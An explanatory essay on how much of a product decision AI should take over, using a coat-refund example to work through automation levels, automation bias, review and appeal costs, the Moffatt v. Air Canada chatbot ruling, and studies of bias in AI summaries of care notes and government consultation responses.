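# Where AI sits in a product's decisions: sorting, recommending, preparing, deciding, and the right to appeal

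## Four roles AI can take in a product decision

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to handle refund requests, job applications, insurance claims, and online accounts that may have broken a platform's rules. Each case follows a decision path, the steps from an incoming case to an outcome that takes effect on someone. The AI may do a small part of that path or all of it, and the product's designers have to decide how much.

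Four roles cover most of the possibilities. When AI organises, it sorts, extracts or summarises information and proposes no outcome. When it recommends, it proposes, scores or ranks outcomes, and a person chooses among them. When it prepares, it sets up a complete action, which takes effect once a person approves it. When it decides, its output takes effect without a person approving that case. One product can use several of these roles at once, for different kinds of request or at different steps of the same request.

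### One refund request, handled four ways

A customer buys a coat online for $140. The zip breaks the first time she wears it, and 34 days after delivery she writes to ask for a refund. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days and faulty goods for a year. Her long message also complains about the colour and includes a photograph of the zip.

In the first role, the AI only organises information. It finds the order, pulls out the price and delivery date, summarises the customer's message in two lines and puts the case in the returns queue. An employee reads this, works out which rule applies, and issues the refund or writes the refusal. The outcome takes effect only then. The AI proposes nothing, but it shapes what the employee sees. If the summary mentions the coat's colour but leaves out its broken zip, for example, a faulty coat looks like a late return.

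When an AI recommends, the employee's screen also shows a suggested outcome, such as "refuse: outside 30 days", or a ranking of refund, exchange and refusal with a score for each. The employee still has to choose an outcome and carry it out, and nothing happens to the customer until she does.

An AI that prepares fills in the whole transaction. For a refund, it might set up a $140 payment to the original card, an email to the customer, and a correction to the stock record. It could just as easily draft a refusal letter. The outcome takes effect when an employee presses the approve button. She now checks a response instead of building one, and agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing because she can agree with a click but has to rewrite something to disagree.

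When the AI decides, it issues the refund or sends the refusal itself, and the outcome takes effect immediately. People still write the returns policy, set the spending limit, watch the weekly totals and answer complaints. But nobody approves the decision on this coat before the customer receives it, and perhaps nobody reviews it afterwards.

### Effect, not label

Product teams use words like "assistant", "decision support" and "agent" loosely, so these words are a poor guide to the AI's role. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) describes One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. The company's agents have different roles. One analyses network data and recommends how to manage power use, and people make the decision. Another builds audiences for marketing campaigns, which marketers review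 before they launch anything, so its role is close to preparing. AI agents in customer service can upgrade a customer's plan on the customer's behalf, and they decide when the company allows this without a person's approval.

The AI's role depends on how its output affects the outcome. If the shop's system sends a "suggested refusal" at midnight unless an employee objects, the AI is deciding, however the button is labeled, because the refusal takes effect without anyone's approval. Similarly, a tool that sorts refund requests by score and shows staff only the top half has in practice refused the rest if nobody ever opens them, though its makers may describe it as sorting.

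Most such cases can be settled by asking what happens to the customer if no employee does anything, and whether the employee at this step has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. An employee who faces 400 prepared refusals an hour has nine seconds for each, so the AI comes close to deciding even if its formal role is only to prepare. There is no agreed number of seconds at which preparing becomes deciding. A court faces the same difficulty when it has to say whether a credit score already amounts to the decision on a loan.

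### Ten levels and four functions

The idea of grading a machine's share of a task comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 MIT report by Sheridan and Verplank, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers have cited ever since. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, printed a later wording in the automation chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard. The table paraphrases that wording from the lowest level to the highest and shows the nearest product role beside each level.

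| Level | What the system does | Nearest product role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists every available action | Between organise and recommend |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Recommend |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommend |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | Prepare |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | Decide |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Decide |
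| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Decide |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the system judges it necessary | Decide |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Decide |

The scale's levels do not map evenly onto the four roles. Levels 6 to 10, half of the scale, fall under a single role because they differ only in whether the operator has a chance to veto the action and whether she is told about it. Level 6 resembles preparing because a person can still intervene, but the action goes ahead if nobody objects, whereas level 5 requires approval. If nobody reviews the coat case over a busy weekend, the refusal waits in a queue at level 5 and goes out at level 6. Organising has no level of its own because the scale grades help with choosing and carrying out an action, and an AI that only organises the case file helps with neither.

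*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. When a refund desk handles a claim for a faulty zip, acquiring information means finding the order and the photograph, and analysing it means working out that the zip is faulty and the one-year limit has not passed. The system or a person then selects a refund rather than a refusal, and implements that decision by making the payment.

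The product roles match these four functions fairly well. An AI that organises does acquisition and some of the analysis. One that recommends also does part of the selection. One that prepares makes a provisional selection and sets up the implementation, leaving the last step to a person, and one that decides carries out all four functions. The FAA's standard makes a similar distinction between the first two roles. It defines "information automation" as acquiring and integrating information, including filtering data and attaching confidence estimates, and "decision aids" as systems that narrow the alternatives or suggest a preferred one.

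The mapping is hardest to apply at the line between analysis and selection. If the AI labels the coat request "likely fraud", that is analysis in the 2000 model, since the label assesses the situation and doesn't explicitly propose an outcome. But if the shop's policy is to refuse likely fraud, the employee who reads the label has received a recommendation. Whether the AI organises or recommends here depends on the shop's policy, which is outside the AI.

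The model also allows combinations that none of the four roles describes. For example, an employee can choose the refund unaided and let software make the payment, so selection is manual and implementation is fully automatic. Most payment systems have worked this way for decades, and it would be odd to say that the software decides anything.

Business writers now use similar breakdowns. Sebastian and colleagues argue that a decision is a set of activities rather than a single choice, and they group these activities as framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem and what counts as success, and learning means monitoring outcomes and making changes in response. Both matter on a refund desk, where somebody chose the 30-day limit and somebody ought to notice if the AI keeps applying it to broken zips. The four roles leave out both framing and learning, but they separate recommending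 an action from authorising it, which Sebastian and colleagues group together under acting. Which of the two the AI does matters a great deal to the customer.

Rasmussen's "decision ladder", a tool from cognitive engineering, charts the mental steps and shortcuts between noticing a problem and acting on it. It does not grade how much of a task a machine performs.

### An experiment on automation and recovery

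Parasuraman and colleagues insisted that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them, and they judged a design mainly by its consequences for human performance. A year earlier, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had studied such consequences in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They asked thirty people to work through simulation trials of a dynamic control task, one in which the situation keeps changing while the operator works. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. They assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both, in various combinations, and made the automation fail several times. They measured the combined performance of person and system, the workload, and the person's situation awareness, meaning her grasp of what was going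 on.

Automating implementation gave the largest gain in performance as long as the automation worked, but when it failed, people whom the design had removed from implementation recovered less well. A trial without failures would have shown only the performance gain.

Two other results complicate a simple rule that less automation is safer. When the selection of options was automated, participants had a lower workload and better situation awareness, though their performance rose only slightly. Performance in this task was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This second result is relevant to any screen that prompts employees to add their own ideas to a list from the AI.

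The 1999 result carries over only partly to a refund desk. Thirty people in a simulator is a small study, and a failure in a control task demands an immediate manual takeover, whereas a refund can usually wait a few days. Employees who have spent a year pressing approve may plausibly struggle to work out refunds themselves when the system goes down, but the experiment did not test that kind of office work. Kaber later questioned how well models of this sort predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In a reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. The result is better treated as a reason to test a product with its AI failing than as a forecast.

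### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. At a refund desk, the employee sees "refuse: outside 30 days", which looks reasonable, and accepts it without opening the photograph. An AI that keeps working but is wrong is a greater risk here than one that breaks down, because the employee has a chance to notice a breakdown.

The FAA's standard describes automation bias as relying on automation as a rule of thumb instead of actively searching for information. This can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem when the automation does not flag it. For example, the AI does not flag a broken zip, so the employee never looks for a fault. In an error of commission, a person accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it, or even despite contrary evidence. For example, the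 employee presses approve even though the photograph is on the screen.

According to the standard, early training may reduce errors of commission among new users, but is less likely to reduce errors of omission or the errors of experts. The standard also recommends making automated and other information equally prominent, which on this desk would mean showing the customer's own message and photograph as large as the AI's suggestion. People can also err the other way, by ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped them, which the standard calls disuse.

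Automation bias matters most when an AI recommends or prepares, because both roles depend on a person to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Review, appeal and high-impact decisions

The 1978 and 2000 models include two parties, an operator and a machine. A product decision also involves a third, the customer, who is affected by the result but sees neither the screen nor the score. Including the customer requires several more terms.

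Human review means that a person who can change the outcome of a case examines it, before or after the outcome takes effect. When the employee checks a prepared refund, that counts as human review if she can reject it. A supervisor's check of last week's automatic refusals also counts if he can reverse them. If he can only report on them, he is auditing the system, which may be useful to the shop but doesn't change the outcome for the customer.

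An appeal is a request from the affected person that the shop re-examine a decision and reverse it if it was wrong. The customer appeals when she writes back to say that the zip broke on first wear, so the coat falls under the one-year rule. Review and appeal often happen together, but either can happen without the other. A supervisor can review a refusal that nobody has contested, and a company can send an appeal to the same AI that refused the request, which gives the customer an appeal but no human review.

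These routes matter more when the stakes are higher. A high-impact decision is one that materially affects a person's rights, money, work, health, housing, education or access to an important service. "Materially" leaves room for judgement, and the same product can make both high-impact and lower-impact decisions. A refusal to refund one coat will seldom qualify as high-impact. The case is much stronger if the shop closes the customer's account because of the "likely fraud" label and she loses several hundred dollars of store credit.

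## How to choose the role, worked through for a refund desk

The right role for the coat shop's AI, out of the four, depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom, whether anyone would notice the mistake and could correct it, and how much time the staff have. The role can differ between outcomes at the same desk. For instance, the AI might approve refunds itself but only prepare refusals for staff to decide.

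### Questions that settle the role

A refund desk can wrongly refuse a customer who is owed a refund or wrongly pay one who isn't. The shop bears the loss from a wrongful payment, but the customer bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal, although the shop also loses if she never buys there again. A team that counts only the shop's losses will therefore put too low a price on wrongful refusals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when a content moderation system should pass a case to a person, prices a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by her hourly wage, and an undetected error at the revenue lost when customers leave. That price for an error is sensible for the company, but it leaves out the harm to the customers themselves.

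Some harm is easy to undo. A coat buyer who gets her refund two weeks late is nearly back where she started, but she may not be if she missed a rent payment while waiting. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's systems into four levels by how severe, reversible and lasting their effects are. In a version from before a June 2025 amendment, systems at the lower two levels could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at the upper two. The amendment was meant to increase transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

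Errors also differ in whether anyone finds out about them. If an AI orders too many coats, the shop will notice the unsold stock. But the shop learns of a wrongful refusal only if the customer complains, and it rarely learns of a wrongful refund, because few customers report being overpaid. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the AI works well. Before the shop lets the AI decide more cases, employees should re-examine a random sample of both refusals and refunds.

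A case may also depend on a fact the system lacks. Suppose an employee told the customer by phone that she could return the coat late, and nobody recorded the call. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on how far to automate different tasks and concluded that people should stay involved where a task relies on unwritten knowledge, involves much uncertainty, or varies widely from case to case. But a person who sees only the same file as the AI won't know about the call either. She can help only if she has a way to find out, such as ringing the customer.

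A high volume of requests, however, is a reason to automate. Irons and colleagues call the need for scale perhaps the strongest one, and every mixed arrangement they list lets some cases through without human intervention. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $5, and checking 10,000 requests takes about 1,670 hours. If the shop doesn't pay for those hours, employees will rush the checks.

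Managers may also have to justify the outcome. *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business* (Ariño, 2025) describes a car rental company that had to reinstate several drivers because it had left their dismissals to an algorithm and could not explain them.

Such lists of questions rest more on judgement than on testing. Irons and colleagues tried theirs on descriptions of three scientific tasks, including genome annotation. This preliminary trial did not establish that tasks go better when people follow the recommendations. A list also gives no way to weigh one answer against another, so the shop needs numbers for that.

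### What three designs would cost

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop receives 10,000 refund requests, of which 9,000 are valid. The AI wrongly refuses 3% of the valid requests (270) and wrongly grants 10% of the invalid ones (100). Employees working without the AI wrongly refuse 2% of valid requests and wrongly grant 8% of invalid ones. Each review costs $5, each wrongful refusal $60 and each wrongful grant $40.

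If employees handle every request, their time costs $50,000. They make 180 wrongful refusals, which cost $10,800, and 80 wrongful grants, which cost $3,200, for a total of $64,000. If the AI decides every request, the shop doesn't pay for reviews. The AI's 270 wrongful refusals cost $16,200 and its 100 wrongful grants cost $4,000, for a total of $20,200. Using employees therefore means paying $50,000 for their time to avoid 110 errors.

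With approve-only automation, the system may grant requests by itself, but a person must make every refusal. Here the AI proposes 1,170 refusals, and employees review only these, at a cost of $5,850. Suppose they correctly approve 180 of the 270 valid requests among them and wrongly approve 45 of the 900 invalid ones. The remaining 90 wrongful refusals cost $5,400. Wrongful grants rise from 100 to 145 and cost $5,800. The total, including review, is $17,050.

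| Design | Reviews | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total if a wrongful refusal costs $60 | Total if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 10,000 | 180 | 80 | $64,000 | $413,200 |
| All automatic | 0 | 270 | 100 | $20,200 | $544,000 |
| Automatic grants, human review of refusals | 1,170 | 90 | 145 | $17,050 | $191,650 |

The example assumes that reviewers miss a third of the valid requests among the proposed refusals, although they miss only 2% when they work alone. The higher rate is deliberately pessimistic, because the requests the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average and reviewers are prone to automation bias.

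The last column shows what happens when more is at stake. Suppose the shop sells powered wheelchairs, and a customer who can't return a faulty one has to go without. If a wrongful refusal costs $2,000 and nothing else changes, full automation becomes the most expensive design. It becomes more expensive than the all-human desk once a wrongful refusal costs more than about $547.

Approve-only automation is cheapest in both columns. It also leaves half as many wrongful refusals as the all-human desk, because a valid request is refused only if the AI and the reviewer both get it wrong. The ranking changes if a wrongful refusal costs $60 but a wrongful grant costs more than $110, because the 45 requests that reviewers wrongly grant then make approve-only automation more expensive than full automation. A lender, for whom a wrongful grant can mean an unpaid loan, may need to review the grants instead.

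### Sending single cases to a person

A shop can also decide case by case whether to send a refund request to a person, depending on how likely the AI is to be right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule that the AI should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). For a coat refund, where a review costs $5, the threshold is about 92% for refusing (1 − 5/60, with a wrongful refusal costing $60) and 87.5% for granting (1 − 5/40, with a wrongful grant costing $40). The AI is right in 77% of its proposed refusals (900 of 1,170) and 99% of its grants (8,730 of 8,830). Applied to these averages, the rule sends refusals to a person and lets grants through, which is approve-only automation again. If a wrongful refusal cost $2,000, the threshold for refusing would rise to 99.75%, and almost every refusal would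 need a review.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) drops this assumption and adds the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of a review. In the coat example, letting a proposed refusal stand costs $13.85 on average (270 errors at $60 each, divided by 1,170 cases). Reviewing it costs $11.15, made up of $5 for the employee's time and $6.15 for errors she misses or introduces. Review therefore saves $2.70 per case, compared with $8.85 if the reviewer were always right.

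Both rules need calibrated probabilities. A calibrated AI is correct about 90% of the time when it estimates a 90% chance of being correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, comments labelled as toxic or not, and film ratings. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The researchers used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

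The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they usually acted. GPT-5-mini did so at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, needed about 91%. When the researchers told a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error was four times as bad as escalating, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length before choosing. Further training on worked examples brought it to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Newer models may do better, but the shop would still be wise to set the threshold from error rates measured on its own requests rather than rely on the AI to detect when it is unsure.

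Staff may not have time for every case that the rule sends them. If they can review only 500 of the 1,170 proposed refusals, they should take the 500 with the largest expected saving, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) likewise recommends ranking cases by the chance of an error, how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and what the review costs. On the paper's benchmark, this ranking beat one based on risk alone on one measure and nearly tied with it on another. The gain depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix. At the refund desk, an expensive coat with a clear photograph of the zip should come before a cheap scarf with no evidence either way.

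### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose the shop keeps the all-automatic design and lets refused customers appeal to an employee. If 30% of the 270 wrongly refused customers appeal, that is 81 people, and if 80% of them succeed, the shop corrects about 65 wrongful refusals. The other 205 refusals stand, 189 because the customer never appealed and about 16 because the appeal failed.

Some of the 900 customers whom the shop rightly refused will also appeal. If 10% do and all of them lose, the shop decides 171 appeals in total and reverses 65 refusals. The appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that customers appeal) is then 15%. The overturn rate (the share of decided appeals that end in a reversal) is 38%, although only 23% of the refusals were wrong (270 of 1,170).

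The overturn rate differs from the error rate for two reasons. Wrongly refused customers appeal three times as often as correctly refused customers, so they make up 47% of the people who appeal but only 23% of the people the shop refused. The appeal process then misses a fifth of the valid appeals, so the overturn rate is 38% rather than 47%. The overturn rate can therefore change a lot while the AI makes the same errors. It would be 18% if 10% of each group appealed, and 80% if only wrongly refused customers did.

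An overturn rate of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 38% of refusals were wrong, let alone 38% of all decisions. Neither the appeal rate nor the overturn rate reflects the 100 wrongful grants, since customers don't appeal when they get their refund. To estimate how many refusals are wrong, the shop can have employees re-examine a random sample of all refusals, whether or not they were appealed. A sample of 200 would cost $1,000 and reveal about 46 wrongful refusals if the employees judged every case correctly.

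Appeals can replace review in advance when the harm from a wrongful refusal is small and reversible. With the same numbers, if each appeal costs $5 to examine and a reversal undoes all the harm, appeals bring the cost of the all-automatic design down from $20,200 to about $17,200, almost as low as approve-only automation. At $2,000 per wrongful refusal, however, the total is still about $415,000, more than twice the cost of approve-only automation. Appeals alone are too weak a safeguard when the harm is that large, because some wrongly refused customers never appeal.

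### The case for appeals

A customer often knows something that isn't in the file, such as a promise made by phone, and has a strong reason to bring it up. An employee who checks the AI's proposed refusal before it is sent may never learn about the promise, but an appeal gives the customer a chance to mention it.

Appeals also matter because software repeats its mistakes. Stewart points out in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) that an algorithm can make identical decisions across thousands of cases. If one employee forgets that faulty goods have a one-year limit, only her customers are affected, but an AI that doesn't apply the limit refuses everyone whose zip breaks after 30 days. One successful appeal can reveal the fault. The shop should then find and correct similar refusals, including those nobody appealed, and it can use these cases to test the repaired system.

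Another argument for a hearing doesn't depend on accuracy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people judge an authority partly by whether it gives reasons they can follow and a real chance to challenge its decisions. He draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them in a way that signals neutrality and respect. He therefore wants accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress. His main examples are online platforms, search engines and government agencies, and the argument is weaker for a refund on a coat. A polite hearing could also persuade customers to accept wrong refusals, so their acceptance doesn't show that a refusal was correct.

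Finally, when a customer appeals, the company has to answer for what its system did. In one Canadian case, an airline tried to avoid doing so.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full fare and applied for the reduction within days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

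British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He reasoned that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

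This chatbot only gave out information, and employees handled the refund claim. The airline was still liable, so a company can't escape responsibility for an AI's mistakes by giving it a small role. The ruling has limits as a precedent because it came from a tribunal, as Business Law Today notes, although Ariño attributes it to a court. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, and a company that submitted its terms might have a better defence.

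### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline agreed that it was misleading but still didn't give a refund. This resembles the last of Stewart's five ways a challenge can fail, in which an organisation accepts the complaint but corrects nothing. In the other four, the person doesn't know why she lost, has an explanation but no evidence to test it, has evidence but nowhere to take it, or faces reviewers with no clear standards. Most rules and research address only the lack of an explanation. Yet if the shop tells a customer that her fraud score was 0.73, she knows why it refused her but still can't check whether the score was right.

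Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had reached an outcome. Complainants with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, or 93%. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11, or 9%. Stewart attributes much of this gap to selection, meaning that the two groups probably differed in other ways too, so the gap does not show that access wins cases. A single researcher coded all the cases and, when in doubt, recorded partial access if the complainant could make specific, testable claims, which would tend to put stronger cases in the group with access. Complainants in all six cases against online platforms had full access but still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability.

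An appeal process also needs rules for how much evidence to require, and when. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a triggering standard from an overturn standard. Information that shows a serious possibility of error meets the triggering standard and is enough to start a review. Information meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

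The coat buyer's statement that the zip broke on first wear should be enough for a review, since an employee can quickly check the photograph and the order. A reversal might also require the photograph to show a fault rather than a cut. If the shop demands proof of a manufacturing fault before reviewing a refusal, customers with good claims will give up, because few of them can prove a fault on their own. But anyone who learns what to say can get a refund if the shop reverses every refusal on the customer's word alone.

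Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would justify reversing a decision and show that common explanation methods don't provide enough. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as "we would have paid if you had written four days earlier". At best, it reveals that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, but the model may still be right about this one.

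They accept three kinds of evidence instead. One is wrong data that changes the outcome, as when the shop's record gives a delivery date ten days too early. Another is a relevant fact the system never considered, such as the promise made by phone. The third is disagreement among equally good models. A company can train many models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would grant a request and 70 would refuse it. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so if the data about this customer are correct, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That seems a good reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it without a review.

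Wrong data are the easiest of these to deal with. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage applicant because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might happen to reveal the mistake, but it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The shop could do the same by listing the delivery date and the recorded fault in every refusal message.

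Other grounds for appeal are harder for a layperson to find. The coat buyer complained about the colour as well as the zip, and she may not realise that only the zip matters. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers to help people work out which facts to raise. A refund desk could hardly afford a case worker for every coat, but including the question "Is the item faulty?" on its form would give customers some of the same help.

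### Objections to appeals

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that appeals could be a burden, because organisations would have to train extra models and answer every submission. But they argue that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it can't support such challenges. This argument is more convincing for a mortgage than for a coat refund, and Stewart proposes access to evidence that varies with the stakes. A simple appeals process is affordable even for coats. The 65 corrections avert $3,900 of harm, so the 171 appeals save more than they cost as long as each costs less than about $23.

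People can also game the process. Huang and Grote warn that people who understand how a model decides can adjust their details to suit it, and that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so. Even if no invalid appeals succeeded, the shop could still receive too many. If all 900 rightly refused customers appealed, 981 appeals at $5 each would cost $4,905, more than the harm averted. The shop can limit repeat appeals and ask for evidence that an honest customer can easily provide, such as the coat itself when the complaint is a broken zip.

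In the example, 70% of wrongly refused customers never appeal, and the share is far higher among people refused by health insurers. This is a good reason to combine appeals with approve-only automation rather than rely on appeals alone. Of the 90 wrongful refusals that remain after review, appeals at the same rates would correct about 22 more. Including a link to the appeal form in every refusal message costs almost nothing and may lead more customers to appeal.

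The hardest objection to answer is that the human reviewers may be no better than the model. If they accept every refusal the AI proposes, the approve-only design costs $26,050, which is $5,850 more than full automation, and no wrong refusals are corrected. If they still wrongly grant 45 invalid requests, they have to overturn the refusals of at least 128 of the 270 valid ones before employing them saves the coat shop any money. For the wheelchair shop, overturning four is enough. A shop can test its reviewers by mixing requests with known answers into their queue.

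The objection is weaker against appeals than against review in advance, because an appeal can add new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses all the available evidence perfectly will not make more errors on average when given more evidence. Real employees don't use evidence perfectly, but an employee with the returned coat in front of her can test the zip, which a more accurate model with only the order record cannot do.

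## Sorting and summarising social care notes and consultation responses

Two real cases, one in social care and one in government consultations, show that a lot of information can be lost before anyone makes a decision, even when AI only organises it.

### Summaries of care notes

Councils in England decide how much help an older person receives with tasks such as washing, eating and moving around. Social workers record the person's needs in case notes, which can build up over decades. Few workers have time to read them all, and some people have come to harm because a worker missed something in the file. A language model can summarise the notes. Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which ones, according to the London School of Economics press release *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025).

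*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether AI summaries of care notes treat men and women alike. The study used descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers at one London council between 2010 and 2020. A language model produced a second version of each record with only the person's gender changed, so Mrs Smith, who could not move around her flat alone, became Mr Smith with the same difficulty. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences and word counts did not match, as well as records in which a swap would change the situation, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. This left 617 records, 361 of them originally about women.

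Four models then summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths. Two of the models dated from 2019 (Meta's BART and Google's T5) and two from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma). Together they produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs in which only the gender of the person differed. (The LSE press release gives 29,616 pairs, but that is the number of single summaries.)

Gemma described women's needs more mildly than men's. The table shows how often some words appeared in its summaries.

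| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |

In one pair of summaries, the man was 84, lived alone and had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman with the same notes was described as independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man had been treated in hospital for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". The average differences were smaller. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men, a gap nobody would notice from reading one summary.

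Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. The 2019 models showed some. BART, for instance, ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" that did not appear in the man's. Gemma showed more gender difference than the 2019 models, so a newer model is not necessarily fairer.

Such wording could change the care a person gets. A manager who reads that a woman is independent may put her lower on the waiting list or offer her fewer hours than a man with the same needs. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some of these impressions but not all. The study measured the wording of the summaries, and no social worker made a decision from them, so the effect on care is plausible but unproven. The records also came from one council and were no longer than 500 words.

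All four models date from before 2025. Google responded to the findings by saying that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Some research published since the models came out points the same way, but it also concerns older models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review from February 2025, covered 16 studies of gender bias, of which 15 found it. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, published in December 2025, used GPT-4 to write 9,600 nursing care plans for 96 invented patients. The plans varied systematically with the patients' social profile, although some variation, such as by age, might be appropriate. A council cannot tell from these studies how the model it is about to buy will behave, so it has to test that model, and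 test it again when the supplier updates it.

### Grouping consultation responses

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to sort the written answers. Consult proposes a list of themes from all the answers to a question, and officials edit and approve the list. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

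*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first evaluation on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six expert reviewers split the answers between them. They saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and could change the ticks.

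The reviewers changed nothing for 60% of the answers, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer kept. If Consult ticks themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, Consult has found two of the three themes and ticked none wrongly, and scores 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two people who reviewed the same answers scored 0.81 against each other, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

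Makinson and colleagues care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, because officials mostly want to know which concerns are common. They call the effect of the reviewers' changes on this order negligible. That seems fair for a broad picture, since the average theme moved less than one place on four of the six questions. But on the question they use as an illustration, the changes cut the top theme from 318 mentions to 250 and raised the second from 277 to 329, so the two swapped places. Without the review, a minister who asked what people mentioned most would have received the wrong answer.

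Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. The tool also often failed to flag answers that fitted none of the listed themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", because they disagreed with Consult that the answer contained no clear reason.

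Some of the 793 were not missing themes. Reviewers sometimes overlooked a theme already on the list and sometimes wanted a place for negative answers. The second problem may come from Consult's design. The tool rewords topics that imply agreement or disagreement to make them neutral, according to *Consult*, a transparency record from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. Officials can see how many people raised a neutral theme such as "freedom of choice", but not which side they were on. The reviewers later felt that most of the themes that really were missing had been on a longer list that Consult produced at the start, and that they should have changed the AI's themes less.

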